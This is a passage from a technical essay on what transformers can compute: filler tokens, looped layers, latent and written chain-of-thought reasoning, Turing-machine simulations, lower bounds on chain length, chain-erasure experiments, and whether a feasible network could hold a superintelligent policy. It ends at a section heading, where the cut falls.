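Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than the task has steps a "shortcut". They proved that every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Many machines have one of fixed depth, because by a theorem from algebra they can be broken into counters and simple memory units, each of which a transformer can handle in one layer. The machines that probably lack a fixed-depth shortcut are those that contain something like the five-cup problem.

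The strip of squares has an especially short solution, which needs only two layers for a strip of any length. The network can find the last time the piece was at an end of the strip, then count the moves right and left since then. Counting is enough because the piece has not been blocked in between. When Liu and colleagues looked inside a network trained on this task, they found attention heads that locate the most recent visit to an end.

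They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 tokens. On new sequences of the same kind, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate for every machine, including the five-cup problem. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training went on.

The trained networks did much worse on unusual inputs. For parity, they seem to have counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so the networks saw almost no strings with 80 ones in training. Accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s changed, and fell sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network, which updates a single state token by token, made no such errors. Neither did a transformer that was trained to write down the state after every step and whose attention favoured recent tokens.

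For each of these tasks, some setting of the weights gives exact answers at the lengths tested, so these failures come from training, as do the missed carries in the addition example.

### Filler tokens

Another way to give a transformer more computation is to put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. These are called filler, padding or pause tokens. Each one has its own vector in every layer, which the network can use as working space. This adds width but no depth, because a vector in layer 50 is computed only from vectors in layer 49, however many dots there are, and the dots don't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom.

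The extra width helps with tasks that consist of many independent checks, such as determining whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. Ordinary attention compares tokens two at a time. With a million filler tokens, each can fetch the numbers at a different combination of three positions and test their sum. The last position then checks whether any test succeeded.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, extended this idea to everything in TC0. They used the fact that logical sentences with majority quantifiers can describe every problem in TC0. If a sentence has $k$ variables that stand for positions in the text, $n^k$ filler tokens are enough for each possible assignment of the variables to have its own token. One layer evaluates the smallest parts of the sentence at all these tokens, the next layer evaluates the parts built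 from them, and so on. A transformer with fixed depth, fixed width and polynomially many filler tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in TC0. Li and colleagues had needed vectors that grow with the input to get the same power.

Filler tokens also help at low precision. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied networks with a fixed number of bits per number and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that such networks can solve every problem in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, but only some of them without pause tokens. Their construction uses one token for each gate of a circuit and one for each wire, and it takes two transformer layers to compute each circuit level.

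This result needs no unproved conjecture if the weights may be chosen freely for each input length. Without pause tokens, a circuit with at most $n^k$ gates, for some fixed $k$, can compute everything the network does. But some functions in AC0 need more gates. For example, a lookup table on the first $2k \log_2 n$ input bits has $n^{2k}$ entries, and by Shannon's counting argument most such tables need far more than $n^k$ gates. At log precision, London and Kanade could not prove that pause tokens add anything, because the known lower bounds for TC0 are too weak.

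London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by the time inputs reached 100 bits. Adding one pause token per bit let the models handle much longer inputs, but only when training also supplied hints. At the $j$th pause token, the hint was the correct answer to "are there at least $j$ ones?" London and Kanade think pause tokens have limited practical use, since a task may need far more of them than input tokens.

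### What large models do with filler

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which two older language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with and without filler tokens, although small models trained to use filler could benefit from it on certain tasks. Some later models benefit without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked about as well.

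The effect of filler tokens varies widely between models. On generated arithmetic problems, they raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% but made no significant difference to GPT-4.1's. They lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens inside the network. In one task, the model had to work out 3da − 79 from a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of their tasks, which makes sense because a decoder's filler tokens can't draw on text that comes after them.

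To see the intermediate results, the researchers converted vectors from inside the network into token scores, as if each layer were the last. In the example above, those results are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without filler, such values appeared in successive layers at the answer position, and adding filler kept that layer order but spread the values across the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation thus resembled an ordinary single pass with more positions to work in, as the theory predicts.

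The network also used what it stored there. Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions with those from a problem that had a different middle value. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer that the other value implied.

### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer adds depth by running the same block of layers several times. Looping a 93-layer network ten times would give 930 layers in sequence with no new weights, but it would take ten times as much computation, or about 2 trillion operations per token for a model like K3.

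Looping also lets a network use the same weights at every input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, one version of the result on regular languages uses a network that repeats a block of 8 layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies 9 final layers. For a million tokens, this makes 169 layers in sequence but only 17 sets of weights.

Merrill and Sabharwal's padding paper also shows exactly which problems transformers can solve with loops and filler tokens together. Let TC$^d$ be the class defined like TC0 but with circuit depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$. Padded transformers that repeat a block about $(\log n)^d$ times can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$. In the proof, the network translates its input into a circuit of that depth and evaluates the circuit level by level.

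Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, checked how far such results depend on modelling choices. With enough filler, softmax and average hard attention are equally powerful, and wider vectors add nothing once each position has enough bits to store its own number. Precision and depth still matter:

| Repeats of the block | Fixed number of bits | Bits proportional to $\log n$ |
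|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC0 | TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | AC1 | TC1 |
| About $(\log n)^d$ | AC$^d$ | TC$^d$ |

AC1 contains NC1, so a looped network could solve the five-cup problem even at fixed precision. As $d$ grows, both columns approach the class NC, which contains every problem that circuits with polynomially many gates can solve at a depth of some fixed power of $\log n$. Unless NC equals P, circuit evaluation lies outside NC, and a looped transformer would need many more repeats to solve it, perhaps in proportion to the number of steps. Looped transformers with that many repeats are very general. *Looped World Models* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that they can simulate arbitrary programs with a fixed number of parameters.

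The looped language models trained so far are much smaller than the largest ordinary models. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. It has eight distinct layers, and repeating the middle four 32 times gives 132 layers in sequence. Its scores on reasoning tests rose as they increased the number of repeats after training. In *LoopFormer* (2026), Jeddi and colleagues trained looped models to work with different numbers of repeats, so users can choose how much computation to use.

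Ouro, a family of looped models from late 2025, went through all the usual stages of training. According to *Looped World Models*, it performs as well as ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters. Ouro's developers found that looping did not increase how much knowledge a model stores, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter, but made the model better at combining facts. This fits the counting bound, because repeating a layer adds steps but no weights to store information in.

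### Reasoning in vectors

Models can also gain depth by feeding a result from the last layer back to the first. In ordinary text generation that result is a single token, while in latent reasoning it is the whole vector at the final position. Either way, each round adds a full pass of serial computation, but the vector passes on far more information. At 16 bits per number, a vector of K3's width holds about 115,000 bits, compared with about 17 for a token.

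Shibo Hao and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On logic puzzles that require searching many possible paths, latent reasoning was right 97% of the time, compared with 78% for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, latent reasoning scored 34%, written reasoning 43% and immediate answers 17%.

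One explanation for the good result on searches is that a vector can represent several possibilities at once, while a token commits the model to one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve graph connectivity in this way. Its vector represents every point reached so far, and each round adds all their neighbours. It needs at most as many rounds as the greatest distance between two connected points. For written reasoning at a fixed depth, the best method known at the time took a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points.

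Training is slower, however, because each latent vector exists only after the previous pass has finished. A transformer can process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel, since the text is known in advance. People also can't read the vectors as they can read written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values hidden behind filler tokens, but they chose tasks with simple, known steps, such as looking up two numbers and adding them.

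## What chain of thought adds

Written reasoning adds as many serial steps as latent reasoning, although a token carries far less information than a vector. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, if it is allowed to write enough tokens. The theorems that prove this also give a rough idea of how many tokens different problems take.

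### Why writing a token adds a step

Within one forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so no other layer can use a result that first appears in the last one. But if the network writes that result as a token, the next pass takes the token in at the first layer, and every layer can build on it. A 93-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers can therefore perform a computation about 93,000 layers long, unless those tokens are filler.

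Chain of thought makes the five-cup problem easy. For each rearrangement in the input, the network writes the new order of the cups as one token. Each pass only has to find the next rearrangement and apply it to the last order the network wrote, so a few layers are enough.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the same idea works for any circuit. The network writes the output of one gate per token, writing each gate after the gates it depends on. Suppose gate 3 is NOT x₁ and gate 4 is x₂ AND gate 3. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the network writes 1 for gate 3. It then uses attention to fetch x₂ and the token it has just written, and writes 1 for gate 4. A circuit with $T$ gates takes about $T$ tokens, however deep it is. The network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number, and the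 width of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

They also trained small transformers on the five-cup problem. The networks solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one, accuracy stayed around 20% in most cases, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Part of the advantage could have come from the extra information in the training examples, so they also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These did better than networks trained only on final answers, but much worse than those that used a chain, especially when they had few layers.

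In the circuit construction, the network's position vectors store the wiring, with one entry per gate, so the network is at least as large as the circuit and each input length needs its own network. A program that repeats a short loop a billion times would need a billion entries. Simulating a Turing machine avoids this by using the same weights at every step.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of states. At each step, a fixed table maps the current state and the symbol under the head to a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. The tape may become too long for any vector to hold.

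Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, get round this by never storing the tape. Each written token records only one step: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The network produces the next token as follows:

1. An attention head averages the moves in all the tokens written so far, counting a move to the right as 1 and a move to the left as −1. This gives the sum of the moves, and so the cell where the tape head now stands.
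2. Another attention head finds the most recent step at which the tape head stood on that cell, and copies the symbol written there. If there was no such step, the network takes the symbol from the input, or a blank if the cell lies beyond the input.
3. The feed-forward part applies the machine's table to the state and the symbol, and the network writes the result as a token.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, illustrate a similar simulation with a machine that replaces "ab" with "cb". A simple machine for this has three working states. In the state "scan" it moves right until it reads an "a", which puts it in the state "seen a". If the next symbol is a "b", it moves left in the state "go back", replaces the "a" with a "c" and resumes scanning. On the input "aab", with cells numbered from 0, its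 first four steps are:

| Step | Sum of past moves | Last symbol in that cell | Token written (new state, symbol, move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a (input) | seen a, a, right |
| 2 | 1 | a (input) | seen a, a, right |
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | b (input) | go back, b, left |
| 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | a (step 2) | scan, c, right |

At step 4, the moves so far add up to 1, so the tape head is on cell 1. The last step at that cell was step 2, which wrote an "a". Following the table entry for "go back" and "a", the machine writes a "c", moves right and returns to "scan". If the head came back to cell 1 later, the lookup would find step 4 instead of step 2 and return the "c". After the machine stops, the network writes out the tape, "acb", one symbol per token.

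The lookup in step 2 of the procedure is harder than it sounds, because attention computes averages rather than sums. Cell 1 appears as 1/4 at one token and 1/2 at another, depending on how many positions the average covers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, which rescales a vector to length 1. They represent cell $h$ at position $i$ by

$$\phi\!\left(\frac{h}{i}, \frac{1}{i}\right), \qquad \phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2 + y^2)}}$$

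Rescaling removes the factor $1/i$, so a cell has the same vector at every position. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 1 and 2, it is 0.949.

The construction assumes average hard attention, numbers with about $\log n$ bits, attention only to strictly earlier positions, and layer normalization that can act on a chosen part of a vector. Under these assumptions, the weights depend only on the Turing machine's transition table and work for inputs of any length. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. One transformer of fixed size can therefore run any program in its input if it is allowed to write enough tokens.

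The number of tokens can be very large. A Turing machine moves one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump to any address in memory, so $t$ steps of an ordinary program may take about $t^2$ steps on a Turing machine. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct simulation that needs at most about $t \log^2 t$ tokens, or $t \log t$ if the program doesn't multiply or divide. It works for three types of network: transformers whose vectors widen slowly with the input, transformers that reason in vectors, and transformers with an added recurrent layer. K3 resembles the third type. Sorting a million numbers takes an ordinary program about 20 million steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 500 million tokens by the direct method and up to 400 trillion by way of a Turing machine. At K3's 200 billion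 operations per token, even 500 million tokens is far too much computation for sorting a list, and a model would do better to write a sorting program and run it.

### The number of tokens

The power of a transformer depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length $n$:

| Tokens written | Problems the transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | only problems in TC0 | $\log n$ bits per number |
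| about $n$ | everything a Turing machine can do in $n$ steps, but nothing that takes much more than $n^2$ | average hard attention, $\log n$ bits |
| polynomial | exactly P | average hard attention, $\log n$ bits |
| polynomial | everything with polynomial-size circuits | softmax attention, fixed number of bits, a separate network for each length |
| unlimited | everything a computer can solve | softmax attention, bits that grow with the chain, special position information |

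A chain of thought whose length is logarithmic in the input length $n$ adds almost nothing, because a shallow circuit can check all possible chains at once. For an input of a million tokens, such a chain might be 20 tokens long. If each of those tokens is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible chains. The circuit has one branch for each chain, which checks that every token is the one the network would have written at that point, and only the correct chain passes. A larger vocabulary requires more branches, but their number is still polynomial in $n$ and the circuit's depth doesn't change. Li and colleagues (2024) used this argument to show that transformers with logarithmic chains of thought stay within TC0, or within AC0 if the number of bits of precision is fixed.

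With a linear number of tokens, a transformer can follow any finite-state machine, including the one for the five-cup problem, by writing the machine's state after each input token. It can also simulate a Turing machine for $n$ steps. A Turing machine can in turn simulate the transformer, which limits what the transformer can solve. Each new token requires comparisons with all earlier ones, so a chain of $t$ tokens takes about $(n + t)^2$ operations on short numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal used this argument to show that a linear chain can't solve any problem that needs much more than $n^2$ steps.

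With a chain of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Any problem in P can be solved in a polynomial number of Turing machine steps, which a transformer can simulate with a polynomial number of tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a polynomial chain in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve anything outside P. Neither direction depends on an unproved conjecture. At log precision, however, the claim that the chain adds power depends on the conjecture that TC0 and P differ. At a fixed number of bits, the chain certainly adds power, because a single pass then lies in AC0 and can't compute parity for all input lengths.

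A polynomial number of tokens can still be far too many in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer can use about $n^2$ chain-of-thought tokens to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another, where $n$ is the length of the graph's description. If that description fills K3's million-token context, the chain of thought is about a trillion tokens long.

### Turing completeness with softmax attention

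A model of computation is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time, it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Proofs that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete long relied on hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention, which real models use. The proof avoids the difficult lookup of a tape cell by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite number of states and a few counters that it can add fixed amounts to and test for zero. Softmax attention is good at counting, and counter machines can compute everything Turing machines can, though much more slowly.

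In one example, the network decides whether a text contains an even number of a's. The counter starts at the number of a's. While it is above zero, the network writes a "subtract 2" token, and when it reaches zero the network writes "accept". With four a's, the chain is "subtract 2", "subtract 2", "accept". With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the machine rejects the text. The network works out the counter's value at each step by counting the a's in the input and the "subtract 2" tokens in the chain, so it never has to store the value.

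Counting ignores order, so this method can't tell "ab" from "ba". Jiang and colleagues proved that without position information the network can't recognise palindromes, so they add relative position information based on the binary digits of the current text length. The network first writes dummy tokens until those digits match the positions of the a's in the input, then does the same for the other letters. This makes the network fully Turing complete, but the text has to grow exponentially. For an input of 40 letters, the network would write more than two trillion dummy tokens before it began the computation. The proof also scales attention scores by the logarithm of the text length and allows feed-forward units whose output jumps suddenly.

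Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on texts of up to 100 tokens to imitate counter machines for tasks such as recognising primes. When numbers were in binary, networks with the special position information were 100% accurate on texts up to three times as long. Without it, accuracy on the longer texts was below 1%.

### Low precision and summaries

Merrill and Sabharwal's lookup needs high precision because the vectors for neighbouring cells become almost identical further along the tape. The dot product for cells 1,000 and 1,001 is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. In the 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the lookup would start to confuse neighbouring cells around cell 60. To tell cells 1,000 and 1,001 apart, softmax would also have to magnify the difference between them by a factor of more than 10¹³.

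Brösamle and Eckstein designed a simulation that survives rounding. They write positions in binary, and in the idealised version with hard attention every number in the network's vectors is −1, 0 or 1. The best attention score then leads the others by a clear margin, which the network can enlarge by scaling up its queries and keys. If the lead is β and the text has $n$ tokens, the total difference between the softmax weights and those of hard attention is at most

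$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

For a million tokens, a lead of 16 keeps the error below 1/4. A feed-forward layer then rounds every number within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that value, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a standard 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

However, the network's depth and width must both grow with the length of the computation, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most of the layers perform a binary search for the last step at which the tape head was on a given cell. The network also writes the head's position in binary at regular intervals, which makes the position easier to find.

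All these simulations keep one token per step in the text, so a computation of a billion steps needs a context of at least a billion tokens, about a thousand times as long as K3's. To avoid this, the network can periodically write a summary containing the tape's full contents, the state and the position of the tape head. The software then deletes all other text, and the network continues from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that with this method the context length only has to be proportional to the tape's length, while the total number of tokens is still proportional to the number of steps. The number of tokens between summaries must be proportional to a summary's length. If summaries were more frequent, they would take up most of the chain, and if they were less frequent, the text would outgrow the context.

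A limited context window therefore limits memory rather than time. Simulating a machine that uses 10,000 cells for a billion steps requires a context of some tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the constant factor. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites an exact version of this result by Li and Wang. Transformers with a fixed number of bits in total and a window of about $s$ tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about $s$ cells of tape. The software that compressed K3's history in the web-browsing test works similarly, but its summaries of web pages leave out information, unlike those in the proof.

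Brösamle and Eckstein tested summaries on difficult Sudoku puzzles. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search program, which fills in a cell, continues until it reaches a contradiction and then backtracks. With summaries after every 512 tokens, a six-layer network learned the procedure well. Without summaries, a network of the same size did badly on long chains when the training chains ran to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved this problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theory better than theories in which precision has to grow.

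A larger network with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest ones, which took between one and nine million tokens each. The network could solve puzzles that took far more tokens than those it was trained on because a hard Sudoku takes more steps than an easy one but no more memory.

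### Problems that need long chains

Proving that a problem needs many chain-of-thought tokens requires ruling out every shortcut. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers with unique hard attention, without relying on any conjecture.

In the simplest case, parity, a network can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, which takes one token per bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that any chain that solves parity needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of bits. Their proof starts from a stronger version of Hahn's result, in which fixing a small share of the input bits leaves each vector dependent on only a limited number of the others. Fixing those bits too determines the first written token, and repeating this step determines each later token.

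Suppose the input has a million bits, the first stage fixes 100,000 of them, and fixing 1,000 more determines each written token. If the chain has 800 tokens, including the answer, fixing 900,000 bits determines every token. The other 100,000 bits then can't affect the answer, but flipping any one of them reverses the parity, so the network must be wrong on some inputs. By the same reasoning, no chain of fewer than 900 tokens can work. The figure of 1,000 bits per token is invented, but the true figure doesn't depend on the length of the input, so doubling the input doubles the minimum chain length.

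The same method gives bounds for other problems, here up to constant factors:

| Problem | Minimum tokens | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$, for the whole product |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Finding whether a path exists in a directed graph with $E$ links and $V$ points | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

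Some problems don't need a long chain of thought. A single attention head can determine whether all the bits in a text are 1, because it only has to look for a 0. For any given finite-state machine, a network with unique hard attention needs either no written tokens or a number proportional to the input length. Filler tokens such as dots are a very poor substitute, since the number needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial.

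Amiri and colleagues found that networks learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits if they wrote at least every third intermediate result, and generally failed if they wrote fewer. They also found that the chains of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, grew at least in proportion to the length of the input on parity and multiplication.

These are worst-case bounds, and they may not hold for other kinds of attention. Chiang and Cholak's softmax network computes parity without a chain of thought, although such networks are hard to train. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some realistic type of transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains.

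### Erasing the chain

A long chain might still be decoration, if the model could have given the same answer without it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied how much accuracy a trained model can keep when someone replaces its chain with text that carries no information about it. They call the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on a task its ceiling. For circuits $C$ of depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, it is

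$$\text{ceiling}_n(d, s) = \max_{C} \; \Pr\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a random input of length $n$ and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. The ceiling is informative only as $n$ grows with $d$ and $s$ fixed, because at any single length a large enough circuit could contain a table of all the answers.

He and colleagues proved three theorems about log-precision transformers, all of which follow from the fact that a fixed number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit:

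- The Necessity theorem concerns erasing. If filler, random tokens or a copy of the question replace the chain, the model's accuracy is at most the ceiling. Making the replacement and then answering takes only a fixed number of passes.
- The Depth theorem concerns imitation. Suppose a shallow process writes chains that differ from the model's by η, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no chain in common. Then the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling by at most η. If a model is right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 20%, η is at least 0.7 for every shallow imitator.
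- The Locality theorem concerns the final answer. Since the model produces it in one pass after the chain ends, a shallow circuit that reads the question and the finished chain can do at least as well as the model.

All three hold however the model was trained, and none requires the chain to be readable or to give the model's real reasons.

To test them, He and colleagues used multiplication in groups, which generalises the five-cup problem. The main task used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network had to name the combined result of $n$ of them. Random guessing would be right 1.67% of the time. Four-layer transformers trained to write the running result were 100% accurate for $n$ up to 128. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. Networks also trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the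 final answer, scored 71–80% with their chains and 1.4–1.9% without them.

Other networks learned to answer without a chain. On inputs of up to 128 rearrangements, two-layer networks could follow about the first 8, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. When a network wrote a chain with only every second running result, or fewer, its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

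Two other groups with 60 elements show that a network may fall well short of the ceiling. The first is addition modulo 60, and the second combines addition modulo 5 with the even rearrangements of four objects. A shallow circuit can solve both perfectly, so their ceiling is 100%. On sequences of 128 elements, networks without a chain of thought solved the first but scored only 25% on the second, because training did not find the circuit.

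He and colleagues then gave the main task, described in words, to open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, the largest scored 62% for four rearrangements and 29% for eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3% at any length. These results support the theory less than they seem to, because the models did just as badly without a chain on the two groups whose ceiling is 100%, and the theorems don't rule out a large network combining four rearrangements in a single pass.

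The last experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a harder American competition. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points for four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Without their chains, the models still solved 13–33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most.

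Changing the chain in other ways had very different effects. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model could still find the sentence that contained the answer. Shuffling its tokens was as harmful as erasing it, even though 33–45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. When the researchers kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, accuracy closely followed how often that part already stated the answer:

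| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already stated |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The three theorems don't depend on any unproved conjecture, but some of the ceilings do. For the 60 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is close to 1/60 only if TC0 and NC1 differ (strictly, if shallow circuits fail at every large enough length). For parity, a theorem of Håstad's about AC0 shows unconditionally that the ceiling is close to 1/2 when the number of bits per number is fixed. At log precision, the parity ceiling is 100%, because a TC0 circuit can count.

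Nobody knows the ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME, and the concept may not apply to them, because each is a fixed set of problems that a large enough lookup table could answer. The large drops show that these particular models depend on the content of their chains, but they don't rule out solving the problems in a single pass. A model may also do worse than it could when it must answer after a row of filler unlike anything in its training.

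### Constructed and trained networks

The simulations of circuits and Turing machines prove that suitable weights exist, and in each case the researchers worked out the weights by hand. Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a program that converts a Turing machine's table into a working transformer. Training doesn't set weights this way, and no theorem shows that a trained network keeps a record of a tape or looks up the last symbol written in a cell. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits they prove for transformers also apply to trained networks, but that their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

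The small networks that came closest to the theory learned the Sudoku puzzles and most of the group tasks from the exact steps of an algorithm that researchers chose in advance. A large language model learns mostly from human text and from rewards for correct answers, and its chains contain guesses, repetitions and gaps. In the simulation of a Turing machine, every token has a known meaning, and one wrong token can change the rest of the computation. Nobody has a similar account of the chains that large models write. The experiment with shuffled sentences doesn't provide one, because He and colleagues rearranged the sentences after the model had finished reasoning. It tests how the model reads its answer from the chain, but not how the model arrived at that answer.

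## Whether a feasible network can hold a superintelligent policy

The theorems about chain of thought suggest an argument that some transformer of feasible size is superintelligent, even if nobody knows how it would work. The argument has three premises:

1. Some process that uses a feasible amount of computing power acts superintelligently.
2. A transformer that writes tokens can simulate any such process.
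3. The simulation is cheap enough to run.

If all three are true, suitable weights exist. This wouldn't show that training could find them.

The claim about simulation is close to a theorem, because a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. It is false only if superintelligent behaviour depends on something no computer can simulate. The claims about feasible computing power and cost are empirical and harder to assess.

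### The computing power of the brain

The human brain is evidence about how much computing power intelligence takes. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of estimate. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second.

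- The mechanistic method counts the operations it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. A typical calculation starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
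- The limit method uses energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
- The communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷, or 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

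These numbers are very uncertain. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. On the other hand, the methods only estimate how much computing power is enough. The minimum could be much lower, because the brain may not do tasks in the most efficient way.

Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. That is about 7,000 times the size of Kimi K3's weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

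A policy only has to store what affects behaviour, which may be far less. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people remember about a billion bits over a lifetime. At 2 bits per parameter, K3 could store more than 5 trillion bits. The comparison is rough, because Landauer's estimate probably leaves out most of what people need for skills such as walking or recognising faces.

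### From human level to superhuman

A program that only matches one person isn't superintelligent, but a computer could improve on that person without any new insight into how thinking works. It could run the program a hundred times faster, which would fit a year of thought into less than four days. It could also run thousands of copies, all starting with the same expertise, and give each copy exact recall of a large library.

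A large, fast team of identical copies has an obvious advantage in writing software or searching the scientific literature, but less of one in medicine if the next step is a two-year clinical trial. Identical copies also share blind spots, and adding more of them may not make up for limited ability. A thousand amateur chess players who discussed every move, for example, would probably still lose to a good chess program.

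Fortnow has similar doubts about mathematics. On the blog Computational Complexity, he writes that using language models to settle P versus NP is like getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI might soon do hundreds of years' worth of research in months or days, and that people have eventually solved many problems that once seemed intractable. They disagree about whether enough ordinary thinking can produce an exceptional idea.

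However, a superintelligent process doesn't have to be a faster copy of a person. The human brain had to fit in a skull, run on 20 watts and grow from less than a gigabyte of genetic information, so it would be surprising if it were close to the best possible thinker at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or at a thousand times that. This makes it plausible that a feasible network can hold a superintelligent policy, but no theorem proves it.

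### The mathematics results of 2026

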